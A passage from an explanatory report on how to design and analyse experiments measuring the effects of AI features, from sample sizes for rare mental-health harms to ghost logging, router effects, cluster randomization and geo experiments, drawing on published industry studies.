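n per group ≈ 16p/(rp)² = 16/(p·r²)

Multiplying both sides by p shows that each group needs about 16/r² events, whatever the base rate. Detecting a 10% change takes about 1,600 events per group. When the event is rarer, each group needs more people to reach that number.

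OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of weekly users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%. The table uses the first two rates and a hypothetical suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 people a year.

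| Event | Base rate | People per group to detect a 10% change | Holdout needed if the treatment group is far larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation indicating suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% a week | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| Conversation indicating psychosis or mania | 0.07% a week | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Death by suicide | 0.014% a year | 11 million | 5.7 million |

If the chat service held out 1 million people for a year, it would expect about 140 suicides among them and could detect a change of about 24%. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, though no newer prevalence rates. If the company held out 1% of them, or 9 million people, for a year, it could detect a change of about 8%. At the hypothetical death rate, 8% is about 10,000 deaths a year among 900 million users, so even a holdout of that size could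 miss thousands of deaths that a product caused or prevented.

That calculation assumes that the company can link deaths to accounts, which would require users' identities and access to death records in many countries. Conversations are easier to count, but a person without access to a chatbot has none, so counting them works for testing a feature or a model version but not the whole product. Memory might also make users more willing to confide in the chatbot, which would raise the count even if nobody became more suicidal.

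The base rates are uncertain too. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. False positives make a test less sensitive. If half of the flagged users have no suicidal intent, a 10% rise in real cases raises the flagged total by only 5%, and the company needs four times as many people to detect it. Outsiders can't easily check these figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no complete public data on how often US users seek support from AI systems over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or on how often the systems respond badly.

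How much a longer test helps depends on whether the same users have these conversations each week. If the same 0.15% of users have them every week, a 12-week test includes no more affected people than a one-week test. If different users have them each week, the share affected over 12 weeks approaches 1.8%, and 89,000 people per group is enough to detect a 10% change. The number needed is between 89,000 and 1.1 million per group, and a company can use its existing logs to find out where in that range it falls before the test begins.

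Live data can be inconclusive even on a very large service. OpenAI measured how GPT-5.1 handled mental health conversations in early real-world use and found a slight improvement over the preceding models, but with "low statistical confidence". On deliberately difficult test conversations, the faster of the two GPT-5.1 models did slightly worse than its immediate predecessor.

### Getting by with fewer people

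Much of the variation between people existed before the test, and an analyst can subtract the part that earlier data predict. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, proposed a method called CUPED for doing this, which Microsoft describes as an industry standard. Let Y be a person's outcome during the test and X the same person's value on some measure beforehand, usually the same outcome. The analyst replaces Y with an adjusted outcome:

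adjusted Y = Y − θ(X − average X), where θ = cov(X, Y)/var(X)

Suppose a user spent 14 hours a week with friends and family before the test, when the average was 10. That user will probably be above average during the test as well, with or without memory. If θ is 0.7, the analyst subtracts 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 hours. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected X, so the adjustment removes noise without changing the expected difference between them. X must come from before the assignment, because subtracting something that memory had already influenced could remove part of the effect. With ρ as the correlation between X and Y, the variance that remains is:

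variance of adjusted Y = σ²(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.7 between past data and the outcome roughly halves the variance, and therefore the number of people needed. Deng and colleagues got about that reduction on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Lewis and Rao similarly used customers' past purchases to remove up to 40% of the variance, but they point out that even halving the variance narrows a confidence interval by only 29%. Past data would have to predict 99% of the variance to make the interval ten times narrower.

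CUPED helps least with rare harms. If 30% of the people who have a conversation about suicidal planning one week also had one the week before, the correlation between the two weeks is about 0.3, and the adjustment reduces the required sample by only 9%. Deaths have no earlier value to use, though age or medical history might predict them a little.

Using a more common outcome as a proxy can reduce the required sample far more. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenage users chat with ChatGPT for over three hours without a break. If the figure is close to 2%, about 80,000 teenagers per group would be enough to detect a 10% change in such sessions, compared with 1.1 million for the 0.15% event. However, a proxy 13 times as common needs fewer people only if its relative change is more than about 27% of the relative change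 in the rarer event. Long sessions might also increase for harmless reasons, such as homework, so whoever runs the test has to establish that the proxy and the harm change together.

Scoring the chatbot's responses takes even fewer observations. OpenAI reported that clinicians who compared 630 responses to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from a new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. A large change in a common outcome like this can be detected with a small sample. But response scores are a less direct measure of what happens to the people having the conversations.

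The company could instead limit the test to people at higher risk. If 3% of users with earlier signs of distress have a conversation about suicidal planning in a given week, detecting a 10% change in that rate takes about 53,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao show that narrowing an experiment this way improves its power when the effect is concentrated in the chosen group and reduces it when the effect is spread evenly. The result applies only to the people tested, but for a serious harm they may be the ones the company most needs to know about.

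Pooling several tests also reduces the number of people each one needs. Four tests with 300,000 people per group can together be as precise as one with 1.2 million per group, provided they measure the same outcome in the same way. Developers could pool results across companies, or one developer could pool results from its own launches. Lewis and Rao concluded that some firms could use repeated large experiments to learn how well their advertising worked on average, but would learn little about any one campaign. Similarly, the harm from one launch could go unnoticed when its results are averaged with those of several harmless launches.

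Withholding several launches from the same group measures their combined effect, which can take far fewer people than testing each launch separately. If five features each raise the rate of a 0.15% event by 2%, testing any one of them takes about 27 million people per group. Together they raise the rate by about 10%, and detecting that takes 1.1 million people per group. The company would learn that something in the bundle was harmful, but not which feature to remove.

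### Checking many harms at once

A company that tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm when there are no true effects. If a trial measured all 809 behaviors in ImpactBench, about 40 would show a significant difference even if the new model had changed nothing.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of outcomes. For 20 outcomes, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the 16 in the working formula becomes 30. For 809 outcomes, the 16 becomes 47. A company that plans for the correction can therefore check hundreds of outcomes with about three times the sample it would need for one. If the company instead applies the correction to a test already under way, a test with 80% power for a single outcome drops to 41% power for each of 20 outcomes, and to about 11% for each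 of 809.

That loss of power is a serious objection to using the correction for harms. It reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more harms, and a company that would rather not find any could add irrelevant outcomes until almost nothing was significant. A less severe alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the outcomes it flags. The analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank ÷ m, and flags that outcome and every one ranked before it. When many outcomes have changed, this procedure finds more of them than Bonferroni does.

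A company deciding whether to launch can avoid much of the problem by using non-inferiority guardrails, which need no correction for multiple comparisons, for a short list of serious harms. It can test everything else at the ordinary 5% threshold and treat significant results as tentative until it repeats the test on new users. Of the 40 false alarms among 809 unchanged behaviors, only about one would be significant again in the same direction. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so the second test should be larger than the first.

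## Holding out individual users and recording who would have been exposed

The sample sizes in the last section assumed that everyone assigned to the AI encounters it, but many features reach only a few of the people who have them. Suppose only 5% of the chat service's users start a conversation during a short test in which the chatbot would draw on a stored memory. Among those users, memory raises the share who finish a long project from 10% to 11%. It changes nothing for the other 95%, so the ITT is 5% of 1 percentage point, or 0.05 points. By the working formula, detecting this effect requires 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.0005², or about 5.8 million people per group.

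The 95% add no effect, but chance still influences how many of them finish their projects, and this noise obscures the effect on the other 5%. Experimenters call this dilution. If the company could identify the users in both groups whose conversations would call for a memory, it could compare only them. Detecting a 1-point change takes 14,400 such users per group, so the company would need to assign 288,000 users to each group instead of 5.8 million.

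Dividing the ITT by 5%, as in the formula for the complier effect, gives the correct effect of 1 point. But the division also multiplies the standard error by twenty, so the test still needs as large a sample. To avoid dilution, the company has to know which control users would have encountered the feature. Its ordinary logs don't record this because the feature never ran for those users.

Wayfair's *When Assigned Isn't Exposed* reports a test of AI-written summaries of customer reviews on the online furniture retailer's product pages. Wayfair assigned shoppers to the test when a page loaded, about 4.2 million to each group, but the summary appeared far down the page and only about 34% of shoppers scrolled to it. Across all assigned shoppers, the summaries changed the add-to-cart rate by −0.01%, which was not significant. Both versions of the page had a reviews section, so Wayfair could limit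 the comparison to shoppers in each group who reached it. Among these shoppers, roughly 1.4 million per group, the summaries raised the rate by 0.20%, which was significant.

The two results don't fit together perfectly. An increase of 0.20% among 34% of shoppers should produce an increase of about 0.07% overall. For the overall change to be −0.01%, the rate among shoppers who never reached the reviews must have fallen by roughly 0.12%. That may be chance, but the feature could also have affected people who never saw it, for instance by slowing the page. Wayfair's analysts check for this as standard practice. They test whether shoppers who did not reach the feature differ between the groups, and whether the trigger (here, reaching the reviews) fired at the same rate in both.

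Wayfair overstates how much filtering shrinks the test, though. It says that when 10% of people trigger a feature, the filtered analysis needs about 100 times fewer observations, but that counts only the people left after filtering. The retailer has to assign ten people to find each of them, so the test needs only about ten times fewer people. The reduction is smaller still if the outcome can occur only where the feature would appear, because everyone else then scores zero and adds hardly any noise.

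### From placebo ads to ghost ads

Dilution is especially severe in advertising because a campaign may reach 3% or less of the people online while it runs. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) compares the remedies. An advertiser can always use the plain ITT estimate, which is unbiased but needs a huge sample or a very large campaign.

Some advertisers instead bought placebo ads, showing the control group a public-service announcement, such as a charity appeal, wherever the treatment group would see the advertiser's ad. The analyst then compared people who had seen the ad with people who had seen the announcement. In one earlier experiment, this made the estimate 31% more precise than the ITT, equivalent to increasing the sample by 110%. But somebody has to pay for the announcements. They also displace the ads that would otherwise have run, including competitors' ads, so the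 comparison misses any sales that the campaign stops rivals from taking.

Placebo ads fail once the platform optimizes delivery. Johnson and colleagues imagine a campaign for Christian Louboutin shoes, with an ad for a sea turtle charity as the placebo. The two ads reach similar people if the platform delivers a fixed number of ads to a fixed audience, but a platform that optimizes for clicks will soon show the shoe ad mostly to people who like fashion and the turtle ad mostly to people who like nature. People who like fashion would have bought more Louboutin shoes anyway, so the comparison has selection bias even though the platform assigned everyone at random. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, observed such a difference on Facebook between two public-service ads with the same eligible audience. Women made up 57.0% of the people who saw an ad about school attendance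 and 50.8% of those who saw one about youth sports.

A ghost ad replaces the placebo with a log entry. When a control user loads a page, the platform holds its usual auction without the advertiser and shows the winning ad. It also simulates an auction that includes the advertiser and, if the advertiser wins, records a ghost ad, which the user never sees and nobody pays for. The analyst compares people who saw the real ad with control users who have a ghost ad on record. The same algorithm selected both groups using the same information, so optimization no longer makes them different.

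This works only if the platform fully controls what appears on the page, and Google's display network does not. A website can reject the ad that Google sends, perhaps because of a secret minimum price. In the treatment group, a rejected ad never counts as an exposure. In the control group, Google never sends the ad, so it can't tell whether the website would have rejected it and would record a ghost ad either way.

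Predicted ghost ads fix this by running the simulated auction for both groups, before the real one. The platform flags everyone for whom the ad wins the simulation, whichever group they belong to. The estimator is:

effect of seeing the ad = (average outcome of flagged treatment users − average outcome of flagged control users) ÷ (share of flagged treatment users who saw the ad)

This is the complier effect formula, applied only to flagged people. The divisor has no control-group share to subtract because nobody in the control group sees the ad.

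Johnson and colleagues warn against comparing the treatment users who saw the ad with all the flagged control users. Websites reject some ads, and this comparison drops the affected users from the treatment group but keeps their counterparts in the control group.

They tried the method on a two-week campaign by an online sporting goods retailer that advertised to people who had recently visited its site. These people might well have returned without ads, so a comparison without randomization would have been especially misleading. The platform flagged 566,377 users, 70% of them in the treatment group. In the published version of the study, Johnson and his coauthors report that the ads raised site visits by 17.2% and purchases by 10.5%.

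Of the flagged treatment users, 99.9% saw an ad. The simulation missed 3.2% of the people who saw one, but they averaged only 1.5 ads each, compared with 20.2 for flagged users. An ITT analysis of the same campaign had about 6 to 17 times the variance, depending on the outcome, so it would have needed a sample that many times larger for the same precision. Google's *A Revolution in Measuring Ad Effectiveness* claims a gain of "up to 50 times", which presumably applies to campaigns that reach a smaller share of their audience.

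The groups match only up to the first ad. Each user's first flagged ad had similar characteristics in both groups, including its format, the website and the predicted chance of a click. Averaged over the whole campaign, the flagged ads differed significantly. One reason is that the retailer stopped advertising to people who had bought something, and the ads themselves caused some of those purchases. Nobody can identify the control users who would have bought something and stopped receiving ads if they had been shown the ads. The estimate of the total effect from the first flagged ad onward is still unbiased, but a comparison of people who had ten ads with people who had ten ghost ads would be biased.

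### Ghost logging for an AI feature

The chat service can copy this method closely. Whenever someone in the test sends a message, the software searches that person's stored facts and checks whether any are relevant. It logs the result for everyone but passes the facts to the model only for treatment users. The first message with a relevant fact marks when a treatment user was first exposed, or when a control user would have been. The analyst drops users who never sent such a message, discards each remaining user's data from before the first one, and compares the two groups. This requires the company to store facts about control users too, which it should disclose to them.

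Ordinary experimentation software can do part of this job. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a Facebook system that automatically records an exposure when the code looks up which version a user should get. If the chat service's engineers put that lookup after the memory search, the system will record both groups in the same way. If they put it at the start of the conversation, the log will include nearly everyone and the dilution will return.

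The trigger doesn't have to be exact. Spotify's *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis* describes a feature at the bottom of a playlist page. The log recorded visits to the page, including those by people who never scrolled down to the feature. Including these people makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the chat service's trigger flags 10% of users and the chatbot draws on a memory for only half of them, the effect among flagged users falls to half a point. The test then needs 576,000 people per group, which is twice the 288,000 needed with an exact trigger but still a tenth of 5.8 million. A trigger that leaves out affected people is more dangerous because the analysis discards part of the effect, so the company should choose a broad trigger when it is unsure.

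To apply the trigger to everyone in a conventional system, such as software that ranks product images, engineers can run the old and new models on every request and log where the outputs differ. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024) note in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* that this is expensive at Amazon, where an experiment can involve billions of observations a day. They instead checked a random sample of requests for each product to estimate how often the change affected it. In a live experiment, this reduced the standard error by 36%, with no detectable bias.

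Comparing outputs is less useful for a chatbot, because the same model will usually word an answer differently each time. The trigger has to be a definite decision, such as retrieving a memory, displaying a summary or blocking a request. When a new model version answers every message, the narrowest trigger is using the product, so ghost logging can exclude people who never open the chatbot but can't reduce dilution any further.

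The filtered comparison depends on two assumptions. The main one, from *Zero to Hero* (2021), is that the feature has no effect on people who would never trigger it. If that holds and nobody in the control group can get the feature, the effect among triggered users equals the complier effect. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) adds that assignment must not change who triggers. Memory could violate both assumptions. If treatment users see a notice that the chatbot now remembers what they tell it, some may stop confiding in it. Their behavior would then change even if they never triggered the feature, and the chatbot would have fewer facts to retrieve, which could reduce the number of users who trigger it. Giving both groups the same notice and settings page would avoid this, but it would be misleading unless the notice explained that memory might be inactive. If the company doesn't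 do this, it should run Wayfair's two checks and, if either fails, rely on the ITT for everyone.

Even if both assumptions hold at first, the conversations diverge after the first exposure. Suppose the chatbot retrieves a stored note that a treatment user is allergic to nuts and suggests a suitable recipe. A similar control user gets a recipe with almonds and sends a correction. The two conversations then contain different facts to store and different occasions for using them. The control group's log still records when the software would have retrieved a memory, but it records this for a conversation that the treatment user didn't have.

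The analyst therefore can't compare the fifth turn in one group with the fifth turn in the other, or people with ten retrievals in each, because either comparison would select people partly on how they reacted to the feature. The analyst can still estimate the average effect of everything that follows the first exposure. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), from LinkedIn, recommends counting all of a person's activity once they have triggered, even on days when they don't trigger again. This approach suits a memory feature because a user who has come to depend on the chatbot may behave differently in every later conversation. The company would have to randomize again at a later exposure to measure what that exposure adds.

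Ghost ads have the same limitation, but it matters more for a chatbot because users respond to nearly every answer, so the groups diverge sooner. Most people who see an ad do nothing, which keeps the groups similar for some time.

Giving the control group a placebo assistant, such as a chatbot restricted to trivia, would not solve the problem. People choose how much they use a chatbot, just as a platform chooses who sees a charity ad. Those who keep using a trivia bot probably differ from those who keep using a capable assistant, so comparing regular users of each introduces selection bias. Comparing everyone assigned to each chatbot avoids this bias but brings back the dilution. That comparison also measures the assistant's advantage over a trivia bot, which few people would otherwise have used.

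The company should convert the result back to the whole population when reporting it. A 1-point effect among 5% of users is 0.05 points overall, or 50,000 more people finishing a project among 100 million users. Reporting only the 1-point effect would exaggerate what the launch achieved.

### Assigning people at the moment of exposure

A company can avoid logging hypothetical exposures by waiting to assign people until they are about to encounter the feature. The Washington Post did this before launching an AI search tool. Readers entered the trial at their first search on the newspaper's site between October 1 and November 7, 2024. The control group got the usual ranked list of articles, while the treatment group got the same kind of list with an AI answer above it, citing up to five articles. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analyzed 37,561 readers,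 26,639 in the control group and 10,922 in the treatment group. All of them had searched, so readers who never search did not dilute the comparison.

Treatment readers searched 29% more often, so although they read less article content per search, their total article consumption was 5.9% higher (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 10.1%). Lee and colleagues also report an 82% increase in total information consumption. That figure counts an AI answer as consumed if it appeared on the screen, even if nobody read it, so a large increase was almost inevitable.

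The newspaper designed and ran the trial, and did not disclose the assignment code, the allocation logs or the intended ratio between the groups. The share of readers assigned to treatment varied from day to day, which can bias a comparison even if assignment is random on each day. For example, the trial included the week of the presidential election. If the newspaper had assigned 10% of readers to treatment in a quiet week and 50% in election week, the treatment group would have contained a higher proportion of election-week readers than the control group, and those readers would probably have read more news anyway.

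Lee and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling the treatment and control labels among readers who first searched on the same day, keeping each day's group sizes fixed. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The effect sizes they report are unadjusted differences between the whole groups, but adjusting for the week of the first search and for readers' earlier behavior barely changed the main ones. The increase in total consumption, for example, went from 1.12 to 1.13 items per reader.

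They also checked whether the groups were alike before the first search. Every difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Together, though, the characteristics predicted assignment better than chance (p < 0.001), while explaining only 0.5% of the variation in assignment. The changing daily shares might account for some of this. Without the allocation logs, outsiders can't tell whether something else went wrong.

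Another concern is that screening for automated traffic removed about 23% of the control group but 17% of the treatment group. The researchers show that the groups' recorded characteristics already differed slightly before the screening, and that the screening hardly changed this imbalance. But they identified bots partly by repeated or evenly spaced searches, and most of those searches must have come after assignment. If the screening removed heavy searchers more often from the control group, it could have inflated the 29% increase in searches. None of these problems could produce the 82% figure, but a modest bias could explain much of the 5.9% increase in article consumption.

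The newspaper's records used browser cookies, so a person who cleared them or switched devices could enter the trial again and end up in the other group. Google's ghost ads had the same weakness, which tends to make an effect look smaller than it is. A chat service whose users log in can avoid this problem by assigning each account to a group.

Wayfair prefers to assign people early and filter them later, because its analysts can then correct a wrongly defined trigger and repeat the analysis with the same data. A company that assigns people at the trigger would have to run the experiment again. Assigning at the trigger can also delay what appears on the screen. But it is simpler, and it suits a feature like AI search that everyone encounters at an obvious moment. It suits memory less well if users can find out beforehand that they have it.

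### When an algorithm decides who gets which version

Ghost logging compares a feature with its absence. Comparing two versions is harder if an algorithm chooses a different audience for each. Braun and Schwartz encountered this in 2018, when they tested recruitment ads for the city of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram. The platform randomly determined which ad each person was eligible to see, but its algorithm then chose which of the eligible people saw it. The audience was 52.2% female for the domestic violence officer ads and 47.4% female for the patrol officer ads. Researchers call this divergent delivery. If one ad had attracted more applicants, the city could not have known whether the ad was more persuasive or had reached people more interested in the job.

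Reweighting the results by gender wouldn't fix this, because the algorithm also uses characteristics that the platform doesn't report. A separate holdout for each ad, which Braun and Schwartz had, wouldn't fix it either. Each holdout gives a valid effect for the people its ad reached, but the two ads reached different people.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how common divergent delivery is by comparing 3,204 tests that had a no-ad control group with 181,890 tests that compared ads with each other. Only 0.16% of the differences in users' characteristics exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation in the tests with a control group, compared with 22% in the tests between ads. Meta puts control users through the same delivery process and removes the ad just before it would appear, but still analyzes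 the results by intention to treat (ITT).

Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and they argue that divergent delivery is intentional. An advertiser who will let the algorithm choose the audience anyway wants to know how each ad performs with the audience the algorithm finds for it. That is a fair defense for a company choosing between two campaigns, but it doesn't help one that wants to use the better message on posters.

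Chatbots can use a router, a program that sends different requests to different models. OpenAI's GPT-5 launched with one in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. According to the launch announcement, quoted by SemiAnalysis, OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred, much as an ad platform trains on clicks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI later removed the router for free users and $5 subscribers.

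Companies have continued to sort requests in other ways. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT announced tests of a system that sends individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025). More recently, OpenAI announced a "Think" button for harder questions, which leaves the sorting to users.

A model's results depend on which requests the router sends it, so they are a poor measure of its quality. A model that receives the emotional conversations will have more distressed users, even if it helps them more than any other model would. The problem remains when a company randomly assigns people to two complete systems but then compares the individual models within them. Suppose each group makes 1,000 easy requests and 1,000 hard ones, and every model satisfies users on 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. The old router sends only the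 hard requests to the large model, so its satisfaction rate is 60%. The new router also sends it half of the easy requests, which raises its rate to 70%. The small model stays at 90%. The large model appears to have improved by 10 points, but overall satisfaction is 75% in both groups.

The overall comparison is correct because it includes everyone the company assigned, and the company can use it to decide whether to adopt the new system, including its router. To test a new model on its own, the company should use the same router for both groups and change only the model behind it. It should also stop training the router during the test. Otherwise, training on one group's reactions would change what the other group receives.

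Anthropic's safeguards are a convenient place to run such a test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests on some dangerous topics, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company could hardly switch the safeguards off for a random group, but it could randomize which of two safer models answers the flagged requests. The software that flags them already runs for everyone, so the two groups' logs would match until each person's first flag. After a switch, Anthropic keeps the rest of the conversation on Opus unless the user changes it back, so one flag can alter every later answer. The analyst should therefore compare people's outcomes from their first flag onward, not individual flagged requests.

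## Randomizing regions, firms or classrooms instead of people

Ghost logging makes a test of individual users more precise, but it can't remove the bias that arises when people in the treatment group affect people in the control group. This interference can bias the estimate in either direction. If colleagues in the control group reuse a programmer's AI-written code, or students pass a chatbot's answers to classmates who don't have one, the test understates the effect. Where people compete, the AI harms the control group, and the test overstates the effect.

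Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work in a town with 400 vacancies, and employers fill every vacancy no matter who applies. Without AI, 40% of the job seekers find work. A researcher gives a random 500 of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Of these, 250 (50%) get jobs, which leaves 150 jobs for the other 500 (30%), so the test finds a gain of 20 percentage points. But the town still has only 400 new hires, as it would if everybody had the tool. The 50 extra people hired from the treatment group took jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have had. Testing more people would make the 20-point estimate more precise, but it would not correct for this displacement.

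Imai (2019), in *Two-Stage Randomized Experiments*, shows that an ordinary randomized test still gives an unbiased estimate of the average direct effect, which is the difference the treatment makes to one person when a given number of others have it. This would help a job seeker decide whether to use the tool, but a government deciding whether to buy it for everyone needs the effect on total employment, which is zero.

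A test can miss harm to people who aren't in it. Wiles and Horton, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Matching Efficiency*, randomly offered some employers on an online labor market an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers spent less time writing and posted more jobs, but their posts were less likely to lead to a hire. Job seekers therefore spent time applying for jobs that nobody filled, and comparing employers' outcomes doesn't measure that lost time. The two groups of employers also drew on the same applicants, so extra posts from one group could have taken applicants from the other.

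The usual remedy is to randomize whole groups, so that people who affect one another get the same treatment. If the researcher gave the tool to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, and people applied for jobs only in their own town, 40% would find work in both kinds of town and the test would correctly find no effect. The groups have to be large enough to contain most of the interaction. Randomizing classrooms isn't enough if a teacher uses the same AI-written worksheets in four classes, but randomizing schools might be.

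### The price of grouping

People in the same group tend to be alike. Students in a classroom share a teacher and people in a city share an economy, so a second person from the same group adds less information than a person from elsewhere. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the outcome's variance that lies between groups. With m people in each group, the variance of a group's average is:

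variance of a group's average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term ρσ² comes from what members of a group have in common, and measuring more members per group doesn't reduce it. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the required sample size.

Suppose a researcher wants to detect an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation from an AI tutor. If the researcher assigns students individually, the working formula gives 16 ÷ 0.25² = 256 students in treatment and 256 in control. If the researcher instead assigns whole classrooms of 25 students, with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, and the trial needs 1,485 students on each side, or 60 classrooms. Larger classrooms would only slightly reduce the number of classrooms needed. With 100 students in each, the trial would still need 54 classrooms on each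 side, or 5,400 students per side.

Analysts sometimes randomize classrooms and then calculate the standard error as if they had randomized students. In this example, that would make the standard error too small by a factor of √5.8, or 2.4. A tutor with no effect would then appear to have a statistically significant effect about 42% of the time, instead of 5%.

Regions contain so many people that even a tiny ρ matters. Suppose the chat service has 100,000 users in each of 210 American regions and ρ for emotional dependence is 0.001. If the company surveys everyone, the design effect is about 101, and the 10.5 million people on each side provide as much information as 104,000 individually assigned people. If it surveys 500 people per region, the design effect is 1.5, and each side provides as much information as 35,000 individually assigned people, which is still more than the 30,400 needed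 to rule out a half-point increase in dependence. The smaller survey needs less than 1% of the questionnaires but loses two thirds of the information. Real regions differ greatly in size, which makes a test less precise than this calculation suggests.

### Running a geo experiment

A geo experiment randomizes regions. *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments* (Vaver and Koehler, 2011) describes the procedure Google uses for advertisers. The chat service could follow the same steps to test its memory feature.

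The company first divides the country into non-overlapping regions where it can separately switch memory on or off and measure outcomes. Advertisers in the United States often use 210 regions that the ratings company Nielsen drew around television audiences. France has no equivalent, so Google's researchers built 29 regions with a clustering algorithm. Smaller regions give the test more units, but people cross their borders more often.

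Next, the company ranks the regions by past outcomes, such as the number of tasks users finished, and pairs neighbors in the ranking. Vaver and Koehler found that grouping regions by size before assigning them narrowed the confidence interval by about 10% or more. Chen, Longfils and Remy (2021), in *Trimmed Match Design for Randomized Paired Geo Experiments*, instead search for the set of pairs with the smallest total difference in past outcomes. They choose the pairs using one period of historical data and predict the test's precision using another, because the pairs would look better matched in the first period than they will be during the test.

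A coin toss then decides which region in each pair gets memory, and the company withholds it from the other. Kerman, Vaver and Koehler write in *Estimating causal effects using geo experiments* that advertisers typically record outcomes for four to eight weeks before a test and run it for three to five weeks. The memory test would need its full 12 weeks. Advertisers often add a cooldown period after the ads stop, because a person may see an ad one week and visit the shop the next.

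### Analyzing the regions

Vaver and Koehler's regression uses one observation per region:

yᵢ,₁ = β₀ + β₁yᵢ,₀ + β₂δᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ,₁ is the outcome in region i during the test, yᵢ,₀ is the outcome there before the test, and εᵢ is the error. For an advertiser, δᵢ is the change in ad spending that the test caused, which is zero in control regions. For the chat service, δᵢ could be the number of users who received memory. The coefficients β₀ and β₁ account for seasonal changes that affect every region, and β₂ is the effect per dollar or per user. Outcomes in large regions fluctuate more in absolute terms, so the regression weights each region by 1/yᵢ,₀.

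One Google advertiser used this method to measure the effect of its search ads, showing them in half of the regions for several weeks. Google reported a cost of $2.40 per click, but in the experiment each additional click cost $3. About 20% of the paid clicks had therefore replaced clicks on the advertiser's free search results.

The regression needs many regions. For tests with only a few, Kerman, Wang and Vaver (2017), in *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework*, add up the outcomes of all the treatment regions for each day, do the same for the control regions, and fit a line to the days before the test:

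yₜ = α + βxₜ + εₜ

On day t, yₜ is the treatment regions' total and xₜ is the control regions' total. During the test, the analyst uses the fitted line to predict what the treatment total would have been without the treatment, subtracts this from the actual total, and adds up the daily differences. Suppose α is 0 and β is 0.9. If users in the control regions finish 200,000 tasks one day, the prediction for the treatment regions is 180,000. If the actual total is 183,000, the estimated effect for that day is 3,000 tasks.

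This works even with one region on each side, but it assumes that the relationship between the two totals would have stayed the same without the treatment. A hurricane or a large layoff in one region would violate that assumption, and random assignment offers little protection when there are so few regions. One pair allows only two possible assignments, so a p-value based on randomization alone can't be below 50%. With six pairs there are 64, and a two-sided p-value can be as low as 2/64, or about 3%.

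Chen and colleagues class time-based regression as a kind of synthetic control, a method analysts also use without randomization. If a company launches a product in one region, the analyst looks for a weighted mixture of other regions, perhaps 60% of one and 40% of another, that followed the same path before the launch. The analyst then uses the mixture's later path to estimate what would have happened without the product. A close match over a long period is some evidence that the mixture will continue to track the region. But with many regions to choose from and only a few weeks of history, an analyst can find a mixture that matches by luck.

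Outliers are another difficulty, because one huge or unusual region can determine the whole result. Chen and Au (2019), in *Robust Causal Inference for Incremental Return on Ad Spend*, propose a method for paired regions called trimmed match. For pair i, let Yᵢ be the treatment region's outcome minus the control region's, and let Xᵢ be the same difference in ad spending. If θ is the true return per dollar, what remains after subtracting the ads' effect is:

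εᵢ(θ) = Yᵢ − θXᵢ

This remainder reflects only how well the two regions matched. A coin toss decided which one got the ads, so the remainder is equally likely to be positive or negative. For each value of θ it tries, the method discards the pairs with the largest and smallest remainders. It chooses the θ at which the other pairs' remainders average zero. Suppose an advertiser spends an extra $1 million in one region of each of five pairs, and the differences in sales are $2, $3, $3, $4 and $48 million. Using every pair gives a return of $12 per dollar. Discarding the pairs with the largest and smallest differences leaves $3, $3 and $4 million, for a return of $3.33 per dollar.

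In one real experiment, the untrimmed estimate was 2.79 with a confidence interval from −1.26 to 5.69, on a scale where the trimmed estimate is 1. Trimming narrowed the interval to between 0.25 and 1.74, but it discarded 22% of the pairs from each end of the ranking, or 44% in total. In simulations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true value 86 to 92% of the time, so they can be slightly too narrow.

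Trimmed match assumes that the effect per dollar is the same everywhere. Chen and Au found that the method still performed reasonably well in simulations where the effect varied, but the assumption is riskier for harms. If memory caused serious dependence in a few regions and none elsewhere, the method could discard those regions as outliers. The chat service should report the trimmed and untrimmed estimates together and investigate any pair of regions that accounts for the difference.

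### eBay's search ads

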